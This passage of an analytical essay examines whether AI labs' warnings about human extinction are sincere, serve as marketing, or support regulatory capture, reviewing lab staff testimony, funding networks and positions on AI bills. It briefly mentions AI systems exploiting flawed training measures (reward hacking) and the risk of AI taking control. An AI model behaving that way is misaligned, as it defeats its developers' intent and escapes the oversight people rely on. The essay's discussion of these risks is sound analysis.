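In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) found that Amodei was warning about AI long before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, before he worked in tech, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Similarly, Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic.

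Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015, almost a year before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely describes in his Obsolete Newsletter how Altman's public statements later changed. In November 2023, when OpenAI was far richer, Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. A reader commented that this was just what one would expect from someone who used the risk to get funding and dropped it when safety became less profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Altman might also have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop.

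Some of the people giving these warnings risked a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause promising not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. After the clause became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he risked the money but did not lose it. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. However, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that a whistleblower can make a good career out of podcasts, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. Employees who stayed, such as Hubinger, kept their salaries and any shares they held, so their finances are weaker evidence of their sincerity.

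An employee of one leading lab told Lovely that they had discussed the risk with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Palisade published interviews with 12 current and former lab employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. These interviews show that some staff are frightened, but not how many. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented,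 according to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Mesazhi's Albanian-language *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* reports that when the BBC spoke to other insiders, who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". One of them, who had known Coxon at OpenAI, thought the fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety company, attributed part of the mockery to the warnings being old news. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is therefore too broad, and "many of the people building AI, especially at Anthropic" would be closer to the evidence.

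The critics and the people giving the warnings also disagree about how the labs treat staff who speak up. Hamiel thinks the labs must like the publicity, since they didn't try to silence Coxon. But thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and that this is especially true of Anthropic. This would explain why people who want to talk so often resign first. Anthropic's public response to Coxon stressed that it was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which sounds like an attempt to calm its customers.

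Whittaker's 2023 complaint, that people who really feared extinction would stop building AI, remains the best argument that the warnings are insincere. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives three reasons they might continue. They may think that the benefits outweigh the risk, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, or that a less careful rival will build it anyway. Smith adds that some of them may hope AI will make them immortal. These may be bad reasons, but people can sincerely hold them. The dates, the money at stake and the private conversations all count against a general accusation of lying. Among the prominent warners, the accusation remains plausible only for Altman.

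### Sincere people with an interest

Bias is harder to rule out, because biased people don't know that they are biased. Believing that your product could end the world is flattering, because it implies that your work matters more than anyone else's. The labs also attract people who were already worried, so agreement among their staff partly reflects who applied for the jobs.

Money can also give employees a reason to think the danger is small. If their wealth depends on AI shares, they would otherwise have to think they are getting rich by endangering their families. Their interests seem more likely to distort the next step in their reasoning, from "this is dangerous" to "so we should be the ones to build it". Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He may be right that it does, but that is a convenient belief for a well-paid researcher. Irving thinks the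 companies exaggerate how trapped they are in a race and could simply stop.

The best way to check for bias is to ask people with less at stake. Yoshua Bengio, who holds no post at a leading lab, and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, are both alarmed. Alexander also cites the December 2024 survey with the 10% median, most of whose respondents, he notes, were academics. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Alexander claims that outside experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, but he gives no figure for staff to support the comparison. To answer the marketing argument, though, he only needs to show that many people with nothing to sell share the fear.

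Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, so he could reply that outsiders may have absorbed its story. But he also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man ran an AI company. OpenAI's founders took the idea from people like Bostrom, so the story spread mostly from outsiders to the industry.

### Do the warnings bring in money?

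The warnings could help the companies even if everyone involved is sincere. The companies' paid advertising, though, promises convenience. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the examples he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy.

Most of the industry's richest firms have also played extinction down. In late 2024, Lovely reviewed the public statements of Big Tech's leaders and found only one current chief executive, Elon Musk, who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said he had never worried about the technology. Over the two years after ChatGPT's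 launch, Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion without help from stories about extinction. The comparison is limited because Nvidia and Amazon already had enormous businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were asking investors to fund a future that did not yet exist, so they had more use for a dramatic story.

In the week of the September 2026 warnings, technology executives met investors at a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco. The BBC reported on the reaction there in a story that MyJoyOnline republished as *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*. George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, said the comments had led him to tell some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also suggested that Anthropic might be saying these things to "gin up more investor support". Huang dismissed Coxon's claims, according to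 several people in the room, and the investor Brad Gerstner called them "ridiculous hyperbole".

Big Technology concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because they invited pauses and might hurt the companies' plans to go public. Amodei called for slower development four days after Coxon's posts. The BBC noted that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round earlier in the year. That valuation came before Coxon resigned, so it doesn't show how investors reacted to his warning.

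The warnings have not helped the companies' public image. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September that the labs were "in full panic" because they believed the public disliked AI and despised data centres. It also explains why the companies' two messages about AI sound suspicious. When companies say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people are unimpressed because they have mostly experienced it as a better search engine. People also ask why companies are racing to build future AI that they say will be vastly more powerful. A company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI will sound either hypocritical or manipulative.

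Axios attributes the suspicion that AI warnings are marketing to a gap in experience. A typical manager uses AI for emails and is mildly impressed, while an Anthropic employee works all day with models that improve quickly, then goes home and talks about them with colleagues who do the same. If Axios is right, even a completely honest lab's warnings would sound like marketing to most people.

### When a motive matters

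Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described left-leaning critics who reflexively answered Coxon by saying the industry was just trying to scare people. The column was also sceptical of the labs but criticised this response as too easy. A speaker's motive matters much more for some claims than for others.

Whether the warnings are marketing matters when they rest on testimony, meaning claims that people accept because of who makes them. Coxon's statement that people in the labs are afraid is testimony, since outsiders can't directly observe how his colleagues feel. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make the statement when it's true than when it's false. Suppose a reader thinks lab staff are equally likely to be frightened or calm. If frightened staff would speak out 30% of the time and calm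 staff only 3% of the time, hearing the warning makes it ten times more likely that they are frightened than calm, a probability of about 91%. If the company would pay calm staff to give the same warning, so that they also gave it 30% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%.

The shares matter because people rarely risk a fortune to pretend to be afraid, so a costly warning is better evidence of fear than a free one. It doesn't show that the fear is justified, since people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

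An argument depends less on trust in the speaker when people can check its premises. If someone claims that a system trained on a flawed measure will exploit the flaw, researchers can train such a system and see whether it does. The result is the same whether the person who made the claim owns shares in Anthropic or hates the company. A motive is still a good reason to check the claim more carefully and to ask whether the speaker has left out opposing evidence.

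Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of the AI industry, applied this distinction to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought the most important part of the thread was what it revealed about the state of mind of people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he saw less reason to think that these people understood how the world works outside their technical field. On this view, a reader can accept that the staff are sincere and still reject their estimate of the danger. Marcus rejects that estimate for reasons unrelated to marketing.

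Short messages are more vulnerable than books to the charge of marketing because they rely mostly on the credibility of the people behind them. The 22-word statement contains no argument, so it persuades almost entirely through its signatories, and a critic who discredits them has answered most of the message. A critic who proved that AI labs were paying Carlsmith would still have to answer the six premises of his argument.

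Some of the premises are hard for outsiders to check. The labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have data on future ones months ahead, as Axios notes, so a claim about how fast AI is improving may rest on the company's word. The company's motive therefore matters again, and outside testing would reduce the need to trust it. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies, according to Mesazhi. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to give its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

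People who say there is nothing to fear also have financial interests, which don't make them wrong either. Huang sells AI chips, and Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the pioneers of modern AI, runs a $3 billion AI company. Marx and Tenbarge sell subscriptions to readers who distrust the tech industry.

### Did the warnings make the labs rich anyway?

Marcus goes further, arguing that a decade of talk about doom has, on balance, made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, whatever the speakers intended. Evidence that the speakers were sincere therefore can't answer him. Each time they "scream that AI is going to kill us all", he writes, venture capitalists put in billions more. He counts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's books among the publicity, so his charge covers independent warners as well as the companies. He adds that the safety research these people sponsored has not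 produced a working solution to the core problem.

The early history supports him. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes how Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, hyped the threat of extinction, and how OpenAI's founders partly justified the company as a counterweight to DeepMind. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but he was in a position to know. Some people in effective altruism agree. In the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one reader wrote that, uncertainties aside, the AI safety community "has created the AGI race".

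The claim about venture capital is much weaker. Investment in AI has grown almost continuously since 2022, so a funding round would have followed nearly any event, including a warning. The same commenter said that ChatGPT, a product rather than a warning, had given investors a very compelling reason to put money into AI. Nvidia's shareholders did extremely well with a chief executive who thinks the warnings are nonsense. For the later period, Lovely seems right that AI companies no longer need fear of extinction to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did.

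Even if Marcus is entirely right, the danger could still be real. But the warnings would have had a terrible side effect, and warners would have a reason to change what they say. A message only about how powerful AI will be may help the next company raise money. It would help less if it also mentioned that the company doesn't know how to control what it is building, as Hubinger did when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

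## The claim that the warnings help large firms write the rules

An AI company could profit from fear of extinction even if the fear brought it no new customers. If fear leads governments to pass rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, the rules protect those companies from smaller rivals. Outsiders can test this claim better than the claim that the warnings are marketing, because companies take positions on bills and anyone can read whom a bill covers.

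### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

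Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would want regulation rather than cash because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

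Cary Coglianese, in an anniversary essay for ProMarket, objects that Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far. The United States scrapped much of its regulation of airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, which does not fit well with a theory in which established firms get what they want. Coglianese also faults Stigler for treating "the industry" as one bloc when businesses often fight each other over rules. AI companies also fight each other over rules.

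Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, added an account of how such rules win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this to the support for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too because the closures brought them more customers.

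In the AI version of this argument, the people warning about extinction are the Baptists and the big labs are the bootleggers. Showing that the people giving the warnings are sincere does not answer this charge, because Yandle's Baptists, who may also have been right about drink, were sincere too.

### How a safety rule could shut out small firms

Many of the costs of following a safety rule don't grow much with a company's sales. A safety report takes roughly as many lawyers and engineers to write whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The cost per customer is far higher for a small firm, which may leave the market or never enter it. The large firm pays too, but it gains overall if the customers it picks up are worth more than the cost of the rule.

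Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each company $20 million a year. A large firm has annual sales of $10 billion, and ten startups have $50 million each. The rule costs the large firm 0.2% of its sales and each startup 40%, so all ten startups close. The large firm picks up $150 million of their combined $500 million in sales and keeps 20% of that as profit. This adds $30 million a year, which is $10 million more than the rule costs the firm.

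| Invented figures, per year | Rule covers everyone | Firms with sales under $500 million are exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to each startup | $20 million | Nothing |
| Startup sales that move to the large firm | $150 million | Nothing |
| Large firm's profit on those sales | $30 million | Nothing |
| Large firm's compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Large firm's gain or loss | Gains $10 million | Loses $20 million |

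In the middle column, the large firm breaks even if it gains $100 million in sales from the startups, a fifth of their total. With the exemption, it is worse off unless the rule hurts another large firm more. A startup that grows past the limit would then pay 4% of its sales, which is still a burden but much less likely to put it out of business.

Licensing rules can hurt startups more than paperwork does. A startup that needs approval before it can release a model has to pay its staff while it waits, and it may run out of money. The officials who grant licences may also come to know the big applicants best.

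Limits on open weights would work differently. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download and run the model. A law that made developers liable for everything others did with their models, or required them to be able to switch off every copy, would make publishing too risky. Startups that build on free models would then have to buy access from companies that keep their weights secret. Such a law would also hurt large firms that publish weights, as Meta did with its Llama models.

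### Who has made the charge

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI startups, brought Yandle's pattern into the AI debate in June 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that his essay described a moral panic spread by "Baptists" and exploited by "Bootleggers". By bootleggers he meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competition. On his firm's podcast, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

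In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused some large companies of creating fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). According to another Business Insider article, he thought they hoped to trigger strict regulation. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which could leave a few companies in control of AI.

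Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit a Big Tech conspiracy. LeCun answered that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open models. Ng's claim holds only if companies are spreading a fear they don't share. Hinton's resignation does not refute LeCun's claim, which can be true even if the scientists are sincerely worried and companies are taking advantage of their warnings.

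Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" those who already had an advantage in the market, though he named no company. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also complained that the EU's data protection law left smaller firms with endless legal costs.

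David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, begins with a May 2025 podcast on which he called loss of control and job losses legitimate worries but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence for some "agenda". On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

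Sacks was answering an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing". The Decoder connected it to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblowers.

According to Newcomer, Sacks repeated the accusation in June 2026, adding "now look how many people are saying it". That number is weak evidence, for the same reason that the number of people who reposted Coxon is weak evidence. In August, Sacks attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

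By September 2026, Sacks had left his White House post. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks suggested that the labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown might be another attempt at capture (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He argued that the labs did not need Washington's permission to slow down. On CBS News, he said that Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make advanced AI safe or "step aside" (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

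Sacks also wanted the authorities to investigate Anthropic and delay its public share offering, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa*. The Argentine article is unreliable on the details. It gives Sacks his old White House title and describes the offering as frozen, but Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the company was still likely to go public that year. Anthropic went public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Sacks's request seems inconsistent with the capture charge, because delaying a share sale until regulators have checked a company's safeguards makes sense if the danger might be real, and he had been arguing that Anthropic exaggerated it.

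### What the firms did about actual bills

If the big labs were using fear to get costly rules, they should have supported the strictest bills, especially those without exemptions for small firms. Five laws and proposals are a fair test of this. The EU's AI Act began taking effect in stages in August 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, its milder successor, became law a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, in December 2025. The fifth, federal pre-emption, would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

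The thresholds below are based on the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, a rough measure of its power and cost. When legislators wrote these bills, almost no startup could afford to train a model using 10²⁶ operations.

| Law or proposal | Main size threshold | Support | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the 2025 code for complying with it | Meta refused to sign; OpenAI and Google had lobbied for lighter duties |
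| SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI wanted compliance with other regimes to count |
| RAISE Act (2025) | $100 million in computing costs at first, then a $500 million revenue limit | OpenAI and Anthropic, once Hochul signed it | Andreessen Horowitz; a coalition that Meta co-founded; trade groups with Google as a member |
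| Federal pre-emption (2025) | None | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, unless a federal standard replaced the state laws |

These entries simplify some changes of mind. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the US should consider licensing the most powerful models. Such a proposal from a market leader closely fits Stigler's model, although Altman also said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. But OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, as Time reported in June 2023. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

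Anthropic also changed its position. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024 and told Newsom the next month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. In June 2025, Anthropic's Clark worried that the RAISE Act might burden smaller companies, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the firm is trying to crush them. Google and Meta did not endorse SB 53 before it passed, but Meta afterwards called it a positive step.

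### Where capture fits the record

SB 1047 is the strongest evidence against the version of the charge that Ng and Vance made. It was the strictest American AI safety bill to reach a governor's desk, and its supporters cited catastrophic risk, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all tried to stop it. Elon Musk supported it while his company xAI was trying to catch up with them. His support is consistent with his decade of warnings about AI, but if the capture theory were right, a newcomer like xAI should have opposed the bill.

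The fight over federal pre-emption is further evidence against the claim. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the largest technology companies lobbied for it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would not want to replace dozens of state laws, each with its own compliance costs, with nothing.

The thresholds count against Sacks's claim about startups. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in annual revenue is exempt from the strictest duties, however powerful its models. AllMind's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering* reports that Amodei cited his support for the law when he answered Sacks. Regulation has favored small firms outside AI too. Stigler himself noted that small firms gain influence when governments make the decisions. Under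 the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest received 3.8%.

Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs conceded that SB 53 took some account of startups, but said that regulating how companies develop AI would still entrench the biggest players. The concern is reasonable for a startup that hopes to train its own very large models, since it would cross the revenue limit as it grew. But it hardly applies to the far larger number of startups that build products on other companies' models.

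A subtler version of the charge fits Anthropic better. The company had published its own safety policy since 2023, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The law cost Anthropic little and stopped competitors from saving money by publishing nothing. Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed the bill, arguing that labs might otherwise cut back their disclosures to compete. The law does give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but the rivals it would affect are OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to write a safety policy.

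Anthropic's more recent demands are closer to what Sacks described. In June 2026 it called for governments to regulate the most capable models at least as seriously as cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. An approval process can keep newcomers out in a way that a duty to publish documents cannot. Whether it did would depend on which models needed approval and how long their developers had to wait, so Sacks's objection about a queue is fair if the system is badly designed.

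A Fortune (2026) headline answered Sacks by saying that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true but misses his point. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, and a critic of regulatory capture would expect an industry like that to be comfortable for the companies already in it.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, took the paperwork for Anthropic's share sale as a sign that the company was worried about its regulatory future. Such worry would be strange in a company about to write the rules. But the paperwork is weak evidence of worry, because American companies have to list the risks to their business when they sell shares, and their lawyers tend to list everything.

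There is better evidence for a kind of capture that has little to do with extinction. Companies can weaken a law, as OpenAI tried to do in Brussels, or persuade Congress to override stricter state laws. The weaker rules would also serve the firms they were supposed to restrain. Fear of extinction makes this lobbying harder, since frightened legislators want more safeguards. Critics have good reason to worry about corporate influence over AI law, but companies mostly gain that influence without the warnings.

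### Warners and critics both have interests

Most organisations that issue the starkest warnings, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, sell no AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, which would wreck the labs' business plans. These groups' campaigning could still help the large labs, as the Baptists' campaigning helped the bootleggers. To show that it does, a critic would have to point to a clause in a law that protects those labs. None of the four laws in the table bans open weights, the outcome that LeCun and Ng feared most.

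A rule can also help both the public and established firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, gives two examples, according to Conversable Economist (2022). Drug companies in the US must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Few people would abolish drug testing because it helps large drug companies. Vance's question, whether a rule benefits the public or the incumbent, leaves out the possibility that it does both. In that case, a legislator must weigh the added safety against the lost competition and consider whether an exemption could preserve some of that competition.

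Exemptions can leave dangerous models under weaker rules, though. Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A revenue threshold has the same weakness. A startup with few customers could train a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, and the exemption that protects it from the big labs would also spare it the strictest checks. Anyone worried about both catastrophic risk and regulatory capture has to accept some of one to reduce the other.

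Opposing regulation can be self-interested too. LeCun's employer, Meta, built its 2023 strategy on giving away models, so it stood to lose from limits on open weights. Andreessen Horowitz profits when its startups grow without legal costs. Gizmodo made the same point about Sacks, who earned much of his fortune by investing in technology companies and was complaining about other people's influence while working for the government. An OpenAI founder helps fund a political group that campaigns against AI regulation, although opponents of regulation accuse the leading labs of wanting it.

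Sacks's preferred alternative also favours companies with money. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, which lets people sue when a product harms them, than through an approval system. The EU is about to try this, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, a startup doesn't have to wait for a licence, and it may pay very little if its product harms nobody. But it still needs insurance and lawyers, and a lawsuit that costs $20 million would take 40% of its sales, the same share as the hypothetical safety rule.

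## The claim that the alarm is organised and paid for

In April 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained that a few rich backers were paying for the alarm about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, critics treated his seven posts as the work of the same network.

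The claim is partly true. The groups that warn about extinction have rich donors and plan their publicity, as do most hospitals and animal charities. The accusation is serious only if somebody hid something the audience needed to know.

### Advocacy, hidden help and fake crowds

To tell an honest campaign from a deceptive one, it helps to ask who paid for the message, who delivered it, and what they told the audience about the arrangement.

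In ordinary advocacy, people argue for something openly, and anyone who asks can find out who funds them. They may hire a publicist, time an announcement to the minute and ask friends to repost it. In undisclosed coordination, real people give their sincere opinions under their own names but hide the help they had, so the audience thinks they acted independently when they had a plan. In astroturfing, the organisers fake public support by inventing supporters or paying people to pose as concerned citizens who came forward by themselves.

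Whether a message is true is a separate question from whether its supporters are genuine. This matters because people treat the number of supporters as evidence for the message.

### The donors

Much of the money for work on AI risk comes from a few people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the Good Ventures foundation and support the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another major donor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people trained with this money went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

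Sacks's figure of $1 billion may therefore be roughly right, but the spending does not explain public hostility well. The donors were mostly trying to persuade experts and officials, and safety groups turned to the general public only recently. Messages about extinction also did worst when researchers tested different themes on Americans, who worry more about jobs and children.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, built a theory on this in a post that drew nearly five million views on X. In Bass's account, stories about doom raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. These in turn support METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for more stories about doom. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog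 conflicted* repeated the theory without checking it, but added some figures. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that a stake Moskovitz and his wife had moved into a nonprofit vehicle was worth $500 million. It later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR refuses money from AI labs, although the labs give it free use of their models for testing.

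Moskovitz's answer deals with the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but a conflict of interest remains. A foundation that holds shares in a company has more to give away when they go up, and some of its grants pay people to evaluate that company. There are also family ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. These are good reasons to have evaluators with other funders, but they don't show that anybody invented the danger. The theory also depends on stories about extinction raising Anthropic's value, and there is little evidence that they do.

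If money from Anthropic's investors distorts the warnings, it might make them gentler. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Coxon's thread accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so it seems unlikely to have been meant to promote an investment in the company.

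The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of the Tarbell Center, which gives grants to journalists, concedes that articles written with those grants end with a line naming the Center. It objects that most readers have never heard of the Center and scroll past. The grants probably do affect which stories get written, since an editor with little money will find it easier to run a story somebody else is paying for. But they are not a hidden campaign, because the articles name the Center.

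### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think that what mainly links the people warning about extinction is a shared ideology, and that the money follows from it. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most followers of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings or allow vast numbers of minds to exist. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

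Gebru and Torres argue that the hope of building AGI and the fear of it have the same source. In their view, people who expect a machine to bring about utopia if it works also expect it to end everything if it goes wrong, and in both cases they neglect the people AI harms now. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can test a system properly without knowing what it is for, whereas AGI is supposed to be for everything. They recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes.

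Much of this is persuasive as history. OpenAI's founders took ideas from Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist, and Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. It is less good at explaining who is afraid. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI" and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, belongs to this family of movements by any definition, yet he thinks the fear is overblown. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the fear late, after long careers in ordinary computer science. In 1951, decades before most of these movements existed, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

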